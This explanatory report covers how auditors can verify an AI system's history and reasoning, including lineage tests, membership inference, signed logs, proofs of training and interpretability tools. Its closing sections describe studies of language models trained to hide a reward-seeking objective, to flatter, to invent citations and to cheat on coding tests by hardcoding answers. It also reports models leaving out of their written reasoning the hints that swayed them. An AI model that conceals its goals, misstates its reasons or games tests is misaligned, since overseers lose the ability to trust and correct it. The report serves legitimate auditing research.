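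The perfect AUROC comes from only 52 pairs on one benchmark and 45 on the other, and the 45 pairs involve just three original models. The method also needs the weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width. It doesn't show which model came first. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) addresses that question by reconstructing family trees from the weights of a collection of models.

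The row for training on another model's outputs matters most to an auditor. This practice, called distillation, can transfer abilities without transferring any weights, and the resulting model counts as unrelated to the original under both Thakur and Khoury's score and Zhu and colleagues' tests. If the vendor had distilled a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use, neither method would reveal it. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares outputs instead, so it also works for models that share no weights. A match is only a reason to investigate further, since two models can behave alike for other reasons.

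Lineage tests can also lead to false accusations. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recounts a July 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of a Huawei model and an Alibaba model. Huawei denied copying. The figure was hard to interpret until people saw that unrelated models typically score about 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure. An auditor who receives a similarity score should therefore also ask for the scores of unrelated models.

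Bin Adil and Aamir's own tool identified the right parent for all 13 descendants in its test and produced no false matches in 107 other comparisons. This is encouraging, but if the tool wrongly matched 2% of unrelated pairs, it would still have about a 12% chance of making no such errors in 107 independent comparisons. The tool can also analyse models made by blending several others, and in one case it recovered the proportions to within 0.011 of the published values.

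### Proving that a developer used particular data

Two models can share training data without sharing an ancestor. Zhu and colleagues trained two networks on the same data, starting from different random weights, and their tests correctly found no common ancestor. An auditor needs other methods to learn what data a developer used.

Suppose a debt-advice charity publishes template letters and suspects that the lender's vendor trained its model on them without permission. The charity could try membership inference, which tests whether a particular item was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts the text. Unusually good predictions suggest that the text was in the training data, but a template letter is easy to predict even if it wasn't.

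Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the charity could never make this convincing. It would have to show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags a developer who didn't use the letters. To estimate that rate, the charity would need to know how the vendor's model would behave if the vendor had trained it on everything except the letters. The charity doesn't know what else was in the training data, and couldn't afford to retrain a large model even if it did.

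The obvious substitutes don't solve this problem. The charity could compare its letters with similar ones written after the vendor finished training, but newer letters may mention new laws or prices, which the model may predict less accurately. It could use unpublished drafts instead, but a published text influences other texts, and the model may have been trained on those. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had chosen the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include other texts that mention him.

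Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence instead:

| Evidence | What the data owner does | Preparation before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Random canary | Hides a meaningless, randomly chosen string in the text, then checks whether the model finds it more predictable than the strings not chosen | Required |
| Watermark | Uses a secret random key to favour certain words, then tests whether the model's outputs favour them too | Required |
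| Extraction | Shows that the model can reproduce a long passage word for word | Not required |

The false positive rate of a canary is easy to calculate. Suppose the charity picks one of 1,000 possible strings at random, and the model later ranks that string among the ten most predictable. A model that had never encountered the string would be no more likely to rank it highly than any of the others, so the chance of this result is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. The calculation fails if the string influences other texts in the training data, so the string should be meaningless.

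Canaries and watermarks are useless for data published without them. Extraction still works on such data, and *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. But an extracted passage has to be long enough to rule out coincidence, and Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

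Cooper's note criticises a study that reported fine-tuned models reproducing up to 85–90% of a book. The study's main measure counted matches of only five words, which can be ordinary phrases, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording. Cooper published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in copyright cases.

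Extraction can prove that a text was in the training data but can't prove that it wasn't. Cooper points out that a model may have memorised text that nobody can get it to reproduce. Even a successful extraction doesn't show where the developer got its copy or whether it had permission.

#### An experiment with a known answer

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested how well membership inference works when researchers do have the missing comparison model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has published the model's training data and methods. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random. Then they repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents substituted into the data. Ai2 had trained its original model on the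 same data in the same order, apart from the substitutions, so that model showed how the retrained one would have behaved without the chosen documents.

For documents the model had seen only once, the main test had an AUC of 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1% it identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training. If an auditor tested 1,000 used documents and 1,000 unused ones, the test would flag about 38 of the used ones and 10 of the unused ones, so about a fifth of the flagged documents would be false positives. More refined versions identified as many as 31.4% of the used documents. Tests without a comparison model did little better than chance.

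Detection was easier when the model had seen a document several times or when evidence from several documents was combined. The test began to detect most research papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. With 13 matched pairs, a test with a 5% false alarm rate had an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection.

The charity might therefore have a reasonable case about a hundred letters taken together, even if it couldn't prove anything about a single letter. But it would need similar letters that the vendor definitely hadn't used, and a comparison model close to the vendor's. Banaei and colleagues got almost the same result with a model that Ai2 had trained on the same data in a different order. With an earlier public version of the model, they needed 87 pairs instead of 13. Membership inference therefore works best on models whose developers publish their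 data and methods, which auditors have the least need to test.

*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reaches a similarly negative conclusion about copyright cases. It finds that membership inference signals mostly reflect wording and differences between groups of texts, not whether the model learned from a particular work.

The developer may also dispute a positive result. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri extended Thudi and colleagues' work in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), showing that a developer could plausibly claim to have trained the same model without the disputed item, unless the item was highly unusual. Suliman and colleagues' reply applies here too, because an auditor could expose a false claim by rerunning the training steps the developer submitted.

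### From an output back to its training data

In training-data attribution, by contrast, the auditor already has the training data and wants to know which examples influenced an output. FG-Trac estimates this influence using versions of the model saved during training. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, need only the finished model and its training data. They estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if the developer had left one example out of training.

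For the model trained on 2, 4 and 6, removing the 6 would lower the prediction from 4 to 3, a true effect of 1. An influence function estimates this effect by dividing the example's distance from the average by the number of examples, which gives (6 − 4)/3, or about 0.67. The error is large because there are only three examples; with 50,000, it would be tiny. Estimates for a large neural network are less reliable because retraining can change the weights less predictably.

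If the training data had been 3, 4 and 5, removing the largest number would have lowered the prediction by only 0.5. The finished model predicts 4 in both cases, so nobody can work out any example's influence without knowing the dataset. An auditor who received the wrong dataset from the lender would get precise-looking answers about loans the model never learned from.

OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, searches the training data of Ai2's own language models for long word-for-word matches with a model's output. Users can read the matching documents. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but the model might have produced the same sentence without that document. The tool needs the complete training data, so an outside auditor could not use it on a model whose developer keeps that data secret.

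### What an auditor can recover

The methods differ in what they require, and some facts are beyond all of them.

| Recoverable? | Fact about the system's history | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Often | Descent from a known neural network | Both models' weights, usually with matching designs |
| Sometimes | Long passages in the training data | A model that reproduces them |
| Sometimes | Use of a particular collection | Canaries or watermarks, or matched unused documents and a similar model |
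| Sometimes | Training on another model's outputs | Outputs from both models, for a suspicion rather than proof |
| Sometimes | Examples that influenced an output | The training data |
| No | Consent and licences | Contracts and consent records |
| No | Records removed before training, and why | Original data and filtering script |
| No | Discarded tests and model versions | A complete log |
| No | Approvals and the reasons for them | Minutes and signed decisions |

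Auditors can't recover consent, approvals or deleted test results from a model's weights, even with better technology. The training software receives data, code, settings and random starting weights, and a fact that changes none of these can't change the model. If the vendor trained on the charity's letters, the weights would be the same whether or not the charity had agreed. The lender's manager chose the 0.45 cutoff after the engineers had finished training, so that decision didn't affect the weights either. A fairness test measures a model without altering it, so a failed test that the lender deleted from its files leaves no trace in the weights.

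The applications that the lender's staff removed are a different case, because their absence probably did affect the model. An auditor might notice that the model is less accurate for people who have recently moved house, but poor labels or a real difference in how these people repay could produce the same pattern.

A lineage test can sometimes lead an auditor to a missing document. If it shows that the vendor fine-tuned a public model, the auditor can check whether that model's licence allows commercial use. But *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that only 8% of the models on Hugging Face include licence details, so the auditor may often have to ask the model's publisher what the terms were.

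## Can records of development be trusted?

Nobody can read consent, approvals or deleted tests from a model's weights, so an auditor has to look for them in the lender's own development records. The lender has as much to gain from flattering records as from flattering explanations. But an auditor can sometimes prove that a record was falsified, for example when an employee has backdated a bias test. A flattering explanation may contain nothing false, because an analyst who picks a convenient background dataset still reports correct SHAP scores.

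Suppose the lender's log states that staff removed 3,900 applications before training version 3 of the model. The log could mislead the auditor in three ways:

- The entry is false, because staff removed 9,000.
- The log is incomplete, because staff also removed 2,000 incomplete forms and nobody made an entry for them.
- The log is true but describes a different model, because the lender now scores applicants with version 4.

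Honest organisations make these mistakes too. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital assistant that drafts doctors' notes and follow-up plans. After a series of delayed follow-ups, reviewers would need to know which version and templates the doctors had used, and how often they had accepted drafts almost unchanged. A log of model versions could be accurate and still omit how often doctors accepted those drafts, which may explain the delays.

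### Signed and hash-linked logs

The cheapest protection makes later changes to a log visible. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, always gives 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code. In a hash-linked log, the software calculates each code from the new entry and the previous code together:

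hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ eₜ)

Here eₜ is entry number t, hₜ is the code that links it into the chain, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text.

A toy rule shows the effect. The chain starts from 0, and each new link is calculated by multiplying the previous link by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Number logged | Original link | Link after someone changes 3,900 to 390 |
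|---|---|---|---|
| Applications removed | 3,900 | 900 | 390 |
| Model version trained | 3 | 303 | 733 |
| Cutoff approved, in hundredths | 45 | 166 | 176 |

Changing the first entry changes every later link. A forger who controls the whole log could recalculate all the links, so the method works only if somebody else holds a copy of at least one link. If the regulator received the number 166 on the day of the approval, the lender can't later present a log that ends in 176 as the original. A forger could easily invent other entries that produce 166 with the toy rule, but nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

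A digital signature adds evidence of who made an entry. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The signature doesn't show that the credit manager read the document before signing, or that the manager kept the key secret.

Neither technique shows that the first entry was true. If staff had typed 390 on the first day, the links would have been 390, 733 and 176 from the start, and the regulator's copy would have matched. The techniques only stop the lender from changing its account later, once it knows what the auditor is looking for. That is still useful, because nobody knew on the first day which applicant would complain. A chain also exposes a deleted entry, but it can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

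*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within training. Each link combines the previous link with the latest change to the model, the learning rate (which sets the size of the change) and details of the batch of examples. The chain runs from the starting model to the released one, so an auditor can check whether the log belongs to the model in use if the developer lets the auditor calculate that model's hash.

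### Inventories and signed attestations

A lender that buys components also needs evidence from its suppliers. This can include an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software libraries in a system, usually with their versions and hashes. If the hash listed for version 3 of a model doesn't match the hash of the model on the lender's servers, the AIBOM describes a different model. An AIBOM is weaker evidence that every component has been listed, since nothing in it shows that one was left out.

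SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a software industry framework that covers how a component was produced. At its first build level, the producer supplies a description of the process. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the description. At the third, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the engineers' own build instructions. If the lender treated a training run as a build, the record of which code and data file went into it would come from the service instead of the team being audited.

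Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to guard a secret key for years. It issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and is tied to an identity such as an email address, then adds the signature to a public log. Anyone can see when the signature was added, which makes backdating much harder.

Similar signatures exist for data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes C2PA, a standard under which cameras and editing programs attach a signed history to an image. The history can include the creator's decision on whether developers may train AI on it. Cropping the image invalidates the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but then the auditor has to trust the software. The lender would face the same problem with payslips, because an employer's signature on the original would not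 cover the income figure a clerk copied from it.

### Secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area designed to stop even the machine's owner from altering the program inside. The chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. An auditor who has reviewed the lender's training code can compare its hash with the signed one to learn whether that code ran.

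Akgül and colleagues found that this protection increased running time by just 3–6%, but they put only the control software and the program that picks training examples inside the protected area. The calculations on the model itself stayed outside.

A more thorough design makes a fixed record of the intermediate results of training as they occur, and later re-runs randomly chosen parts in secure hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey, reports that one such system added 11–36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, it stored 179–304 gigabytes for every 2,048 examples. At that rate, 46,100 examples would need roughly 4 to 7 terabytes of storage, which a bank could afford.

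The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area, and Balan and colleagues note that attackers can compromise such hardware. Even a perfect chip can't show whether the data it receives is accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted computing can show that the report came from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. At the lender, it could show that the training program read a file of 46,100 applications with a certain hash, but not what staff had done to the file the day before.

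### Proof of training data

Choosing the training data after the fact is a particular danger because different data can give the same model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed an early defence for large models. The developer calculates a hash of every training example and combines them into a seed, the number that controls the random choices in training:

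s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

The examples are d₁ to dₐ, and r is a small random number that the developer picks. The seed s determines the model's starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later changes one example in the reported data, the seed, starting weights and order all change, so the checkpoints saved during training no longer match the developer's account of it.

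The developer gives the auditor the data, code and checkpoints. The auditor can then run two kinds of test.

Like membership inference, the low-compute test looks for unusually good predictions of a text. A language model's predictions improve most just after it trains on the text, and the improvement gradually fades. The auditor samples 1% of the examples from each stretch of training and checks whether the improvement appears at the right checkpoint. Choi and colleagues estimate that this test and the seed check together take 1.3% of the original training computation. In experiments with a small version of GPT-2, the test exposed invented checkpoints and could detect when the developer had skipped even a small share of the reported data.

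Testing the model on the disclosed training examples can't detect secretly added data, because the auditor doesn't have the added examples. To detect them, the auditor has to repeat part of the training from one checkpoint and see whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because rounding normally differs between runs.

The GPT-2 experiment had 18 stretches of training. If a vendor had added hidden data in nine of them, an auditor who repeated three at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the nine. If only one stretch had hidden data, the chance would fall to one in six. A large addition would probably be noticed because it would move the weights unusually far, but a modest one could go unnoticed. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, because either may involve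 very little data.

The auditor also needs hardware that can repeat the training, and full access to the data and weights. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model learns from attempts it makes during training and nobody can list that data in advance. This omission is a serious gap for current language models. The random number r creates another gap. Its purpose is to let a developer train several versions on the same data, so the lender could train five and submit a perfect record of only the one it kept.

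### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer that refuses to hand over its data and weights can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to each, a short value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof that running a stated training program on the committed data gives the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or weights, and the developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes if the claim is false.

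Checking can be much faster than training because the checker doesn't repeat the arithmetic. Much of a neural network's computation consists of very long sums. Xia and colleagues describe a procedure called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of random questions. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A developer who claimed a wrong sum would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer in one of them.

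Producing the proof is the part that takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for.

A full proof may already be practical for a model as simple as the lender's. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) re-ran a 2023 system that proves the training of a logistic regression, a standard type of credit model. For about 1,000 parameters, the commitment took 3,690 seconds and the proof took 600 seconds, just under 72 minutes in total. Checking the proof took 30 seconds.

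Costs rise steeply for neural networks:

| Source of the figures | What one proof covers | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, as reported by Liang and colleagues | One full training step of an image network | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 16.8 s | 0.0076 s |
| VeriLoRA, as measured by Xia and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 7 billion | 253 s | 39.7 s |
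| VeriLoRA, as measured by Xia and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 327 s | 46.9 s |
| Liang and colleagues | One test score, not training | 13 billion | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

The October 2025 system by Akgül and colleagues can prove a single training step quickly, but proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. More machines would shorten this, and the system can merge the 10,000 proofs into one that takes 0.13 seconds to check. The bigger limitation is that the system trains only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Proving that somebody trained the whole model properly would take far more computation.

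VeriLoRA also trains only an adapter. At the speed Xia and colleagues measured for the 13-billion-parameter model, 10,000 steps would take 38 days to prove and more than five days to check one by one. For the 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took about 11,100 times as long as running it. An hour of ordinary fine-tuning would therefore take about 15 months to prove on the same machine.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by proving less. In their October 2026 system, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The system doesn't examine how the developer trained the model. Liang and colleagues got the 131-second figure by adding up benchmarks of separate operations, run on artificial data with the dimensions of a 13-billion-parameter model. They didn't time a complete proof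 for a real model of that size. At their measured rates, the commitment would take roughly another half hour, though the developer makes it only once.

The order of events is the most useful part of the record for an auditor, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. This partly solves the problem of leaked test cases, but a model trained on stolen data could get the same score and a valid proof of it.

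Proofs that a committed model produced a particular output have advanced further than proofs of training. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. That is fast enough for some live services. Such proofs would help an auditor who suspects that the lender's vendor has quietly replaced the model it sold with a cheaper one.

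An auditor should still read the exact statement a proof covers. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a model's advertised design and parameter count but picks weights that make most of the calculation pointless. The proof is valid, but the model does only the work of a much smaller one. They also found that in one public code base, someone could change a model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the software never tied the weights to the claim.

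### Joining the proofs together

Proofs of separate steps can each be valid but refer to different models. Suppose the lender proves that it trained one model on the committed applications, and also proves that some committed model gave the applicant a score of 0.38. If the two proofs refer to different model commitments, the auditor still doesn't know how the lender trained the model it used to refuse the applicant.

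Balan and colleagues set out what a complete chain would require. Their framework divides an AI pipeline into six stages:

1. Check the raw data, for example through signatures on the original documents.
2. Select and convert the data for training.
3. Train the model.
4. Test it.
5. Use it to produce outputs.
6. Remove the influence of particular data when somebody has a right to demand it.

They found systems for proving parts of most stages, but few that connect the output of one stage to the input of the next. In 2025 they knew of no system that covered the whole pipeline. They propose that each stage begin by checking the previous stage's commitments and end by publishing its own. A single proof of the whole pipeline would be wasteful, since the lender would have to prove the training again for every applicant.

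The missing connections between proofs of training and proofs of outputs are partly an engineering problem. The software for each often rounds numbers differently, so the two proofs may describe different models. ZKAudit, a 2024 system, shows that developers can link them, at costs from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for a more extensive one.

A larger gap lies between the raw data and the training file, where the lender's staff removed 3,900 applications. Balan and colleagues cite proofs for simple operations such as filtering and sorting tables. With these, the lender could in principle prove that it removed everyone who had moved house within the year and nobody else. The proof would begin with the raw file the lender had committed to, so it wouldn't cover paper forms thrown away before scanning.

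Most of these proofs also create a confidentiality problem, because they reveal the model's design, though not its weights. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue a certificate. The public would then have to trust the regulator, which seems acceptable in banking, where supervisors already see confidential files.

### What proofs leave to the auditor

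Cryptography can't establish whether the lender obtained its data lawfully. In Akgül and colleagues' system, every training example carries a licence tag, and the proof shows that the developer used only examples with permitted tags. It can also enforce quotas, such as a limit of 5% on medical examples. But a person or another program assigned the tags. If a clerk at the vendor marked a charity's unlicensed letters as licensed, the proof would still be valid.

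A proof also can't establish that the labels are correct. It can show that the lender trained on a file that listed 4,000 borrowers as having defaulted, but not that those borrowers had really missed their payments.

Unrecorded tests are even harder to rule out, because a proof covers only the calculations someone chose to prove. The lender can prove that it ran one fairness test, but not that it ran no others.

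Auditors can address the first two gaps by sampling. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an auditor who compares 60 randomly chosen labels with the borrowers' payment records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The auditor can check permission to use the data for the same 60 people. Checking entries in the training file exposes false ones. To find missing entries, the auditor should start from another record, such as the accounts department's list of loans, and look for those borrowers in the file. A hash-linked log makes both checks more useful, because the lender can't correct the file once it knows which names the auditor has drawn.

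Interviews are most useful for finding unrecorded tests. The auditor can ask the engineers separately which tests they ran and which versions they abandoned. Their answers aren't sufficient evidence, but the auditor can use them to decide where to look. If the log lists one training run and the cloud computing bill covers 20, the developer has to explain the other 19. Xia and colleagues mention a proposal, meant for the largest developers, to monitor traffic between the machines in a data centre through a physical tap. An auditor might use this to detect training that the developer left out of its log.

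Legal penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects to get away with it. Suppose a vendor would gain £200,000 from hiding some of its training data, and would keep the money even if caught. If the auditor has a one-in-six chance of finding the hidden data, the penalty has to exceed £1.2 million for the vendor to expect a loss from lying. If the chance is 90%, a penalty of about £223,000 is enough.

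Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). This fine doesn't apply to false answers given to a private auditor, so the audit contract should include its own penalty and require a named manager to sign for the completeness of the records. Penalties don't prevent honest mistakes, however. If a clerk wrongly believes that a payment thirty days late counts as a default, the auditor will find the mistake only by checking the labels.

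## Do newer methods of looking inside language models close the gap?

The lender's credit model takes an applicant's income and debt and returns a score. Suppose the lender adds a chat assistant, built on a language model, to handle applications. The assistant searches the lender's files for the current lending policy, sends the applicant's income and debt to the credit model, and writes a reply. A filter then deletes anything that looks like legal advice. A single refusal now depends on two models, a search tool, a policy document and a filter.

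### Attribution for a loan assistant

Attribution methods divide one number among the inputs, but the assistant's reply is a sequence of tokens. If the instructions, conversation, policy and score come to 2,000 tokens and the reply to 300, scoring every input token for every output token gives 600,000 scores. These leave out the effect of the reply's earlier words on its later ones. An analyst can score whole sentences or documents instead, but then has to choose how to group the text. It is also unclear what a missing word means. Deleting "below" from "refuse applicants who score below 0.45" leaves "refuse applicants who score 0.45", an instruction that nobody would write.

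Even a perfect attribution could miss the fault. Suppose the lender lowers its cutoff from 0.45 to 0.35, but the search tool still returns the old policy, so the assistant refuses an applicant who scored 0.38. The attribution would correctly identify "0.38" and "0.45" as the tokens that mattered. To discover that the applicant should have got the loan, the auditor needs the date the new policy took effect and a log of which document the tool returned.

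In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend attribution for triage, debugging and initial auditing, but consider it insufficient on its own for explaining the internal computation. The filter is a further problem because it isn't part of the language model. Hohensinner and colleagues call such components grey zones, since a system may or may not have them. If the filter deleted a sentence about the applicant's right to complain, an auditor who examined only the language model would find nothing wrong.

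*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance for multi-step agents will depend mainly on reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes, and less on the reasoning the model writes down.

### The model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is easier to read than 600,000 scores. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

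In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues (not the group that traced Shapley values through chains of models), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rates also depend on the grader, as three ways of classifying the same cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

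A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, though shorter final answers could also explain the difference. Either way, an auditor of the loan assistant should ask for the stored reasoning as well as the messages that customers received.

Suppose an applicant's claim that the branch manager has already promised approval sways the assistant. The assistant might still give only income and debt as its reasons. The auditor can test for this by deleting the claim and running the application again, say 30 times. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated experiments of this kind. In one, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min"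 to "a" and "b", the model misdescribed the code in one of 30. A full investigation cost about $1–2.

Asking the model to predict the result of such an edit has no clear advantage over asking another model. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. The auditor should therefore test the model's account of itself, even if the model has been trained to explain itself.

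### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model through its internal computation. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect particular information in the activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes did as well as a language model that read the full reasoning afterwards.

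A probe looks for something its designer already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder can suggest things to look for. It approximates each activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each *d* is a direction, or feature, and each *a* is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once.

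Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second. It also equals 2 times the third. The penalty favours the second description because it uses one feature instead of two. But both descriptions are exact, and the arithmetic doesn't show which one the model uses.

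Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. If a feature responds to refusals, they might label it "refusal", although it could represent something that usually accompanies refusals, such as an apology. To test the label, they need to change the feature and see how the model's output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2025, in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They drew a graph of which features influenced which others, known as a circuit, and found that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

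For the loan assistant, an auditor could suppress a feature that seems to represent the applicant's nationality and see whether the decision changes. This test would give stronger evidence than a highlighted word, but it would take more work, since Lindsey and colleagues' graphs required a lot of human effort for each prompt.

The features in the Dallas graph belonged to a replacement model that imitates Claude, so the graph was only a hypothesis about Claude until the intervention confirmed it. Barez and colleagues warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may be illusory or have no causal role, and that a circuit may cover only part of the computation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says that fully explaining how agents carry out long tasks is far beyond current methods. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) says that the field has no standard auditing procedures.

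#### Activations in plain English

Anthropic introduced a method with more readable output in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. According to Šekrst and Geld, the rebuilt activations capture about 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

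Šekrst and Geld object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation. A sentence could let the second copy find the right numbers while giving a false account of what they do, just as a postcode identifies a street without describing it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions but found that prolonged training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks, even though every measure improves early on.

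### The hidden-objective experiment

Researchers can measure how useful these tools are by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known such test in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that grades its answers during training. This objective can conflict with what users want. They instilled it partly by training the model on documents that described the behaviour, and then trained the model further to conceal its objective.

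Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what objective the researchers had planted. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Features from a sparse autoencoder helped the teams see which concepts became active and infer what the model was pursuing. The teams also had other techniques, such as making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

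In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave the same model to an automated investigator that could chat with it, inspect its features and search its training data by meaning. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixed on an early theory. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to success. However, Anthropic had developed the investigator on this model, so the success rates may be different for other models.

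The experiment shows that auditors can find an objective a model has learned to conceal. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of a tool from the skill of its users, and a team that used both features and data couldn't say how it would have done with only one.

A newer result suggests that auditors may not need a model's training data. According to the abstract of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), automated investigators with natural language autoencoders were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than those without them, and could succeed without its training data.

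### Automated auditors in 2026

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or inventing citations. An automated investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
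|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts for writing the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answers | No | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools required only sending text to the model and controlling the format. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents describing the behaviour and a weaker form of concealment training. With stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points.

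Some tools found the evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of programming tests, yet the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current model might have used this evidence.

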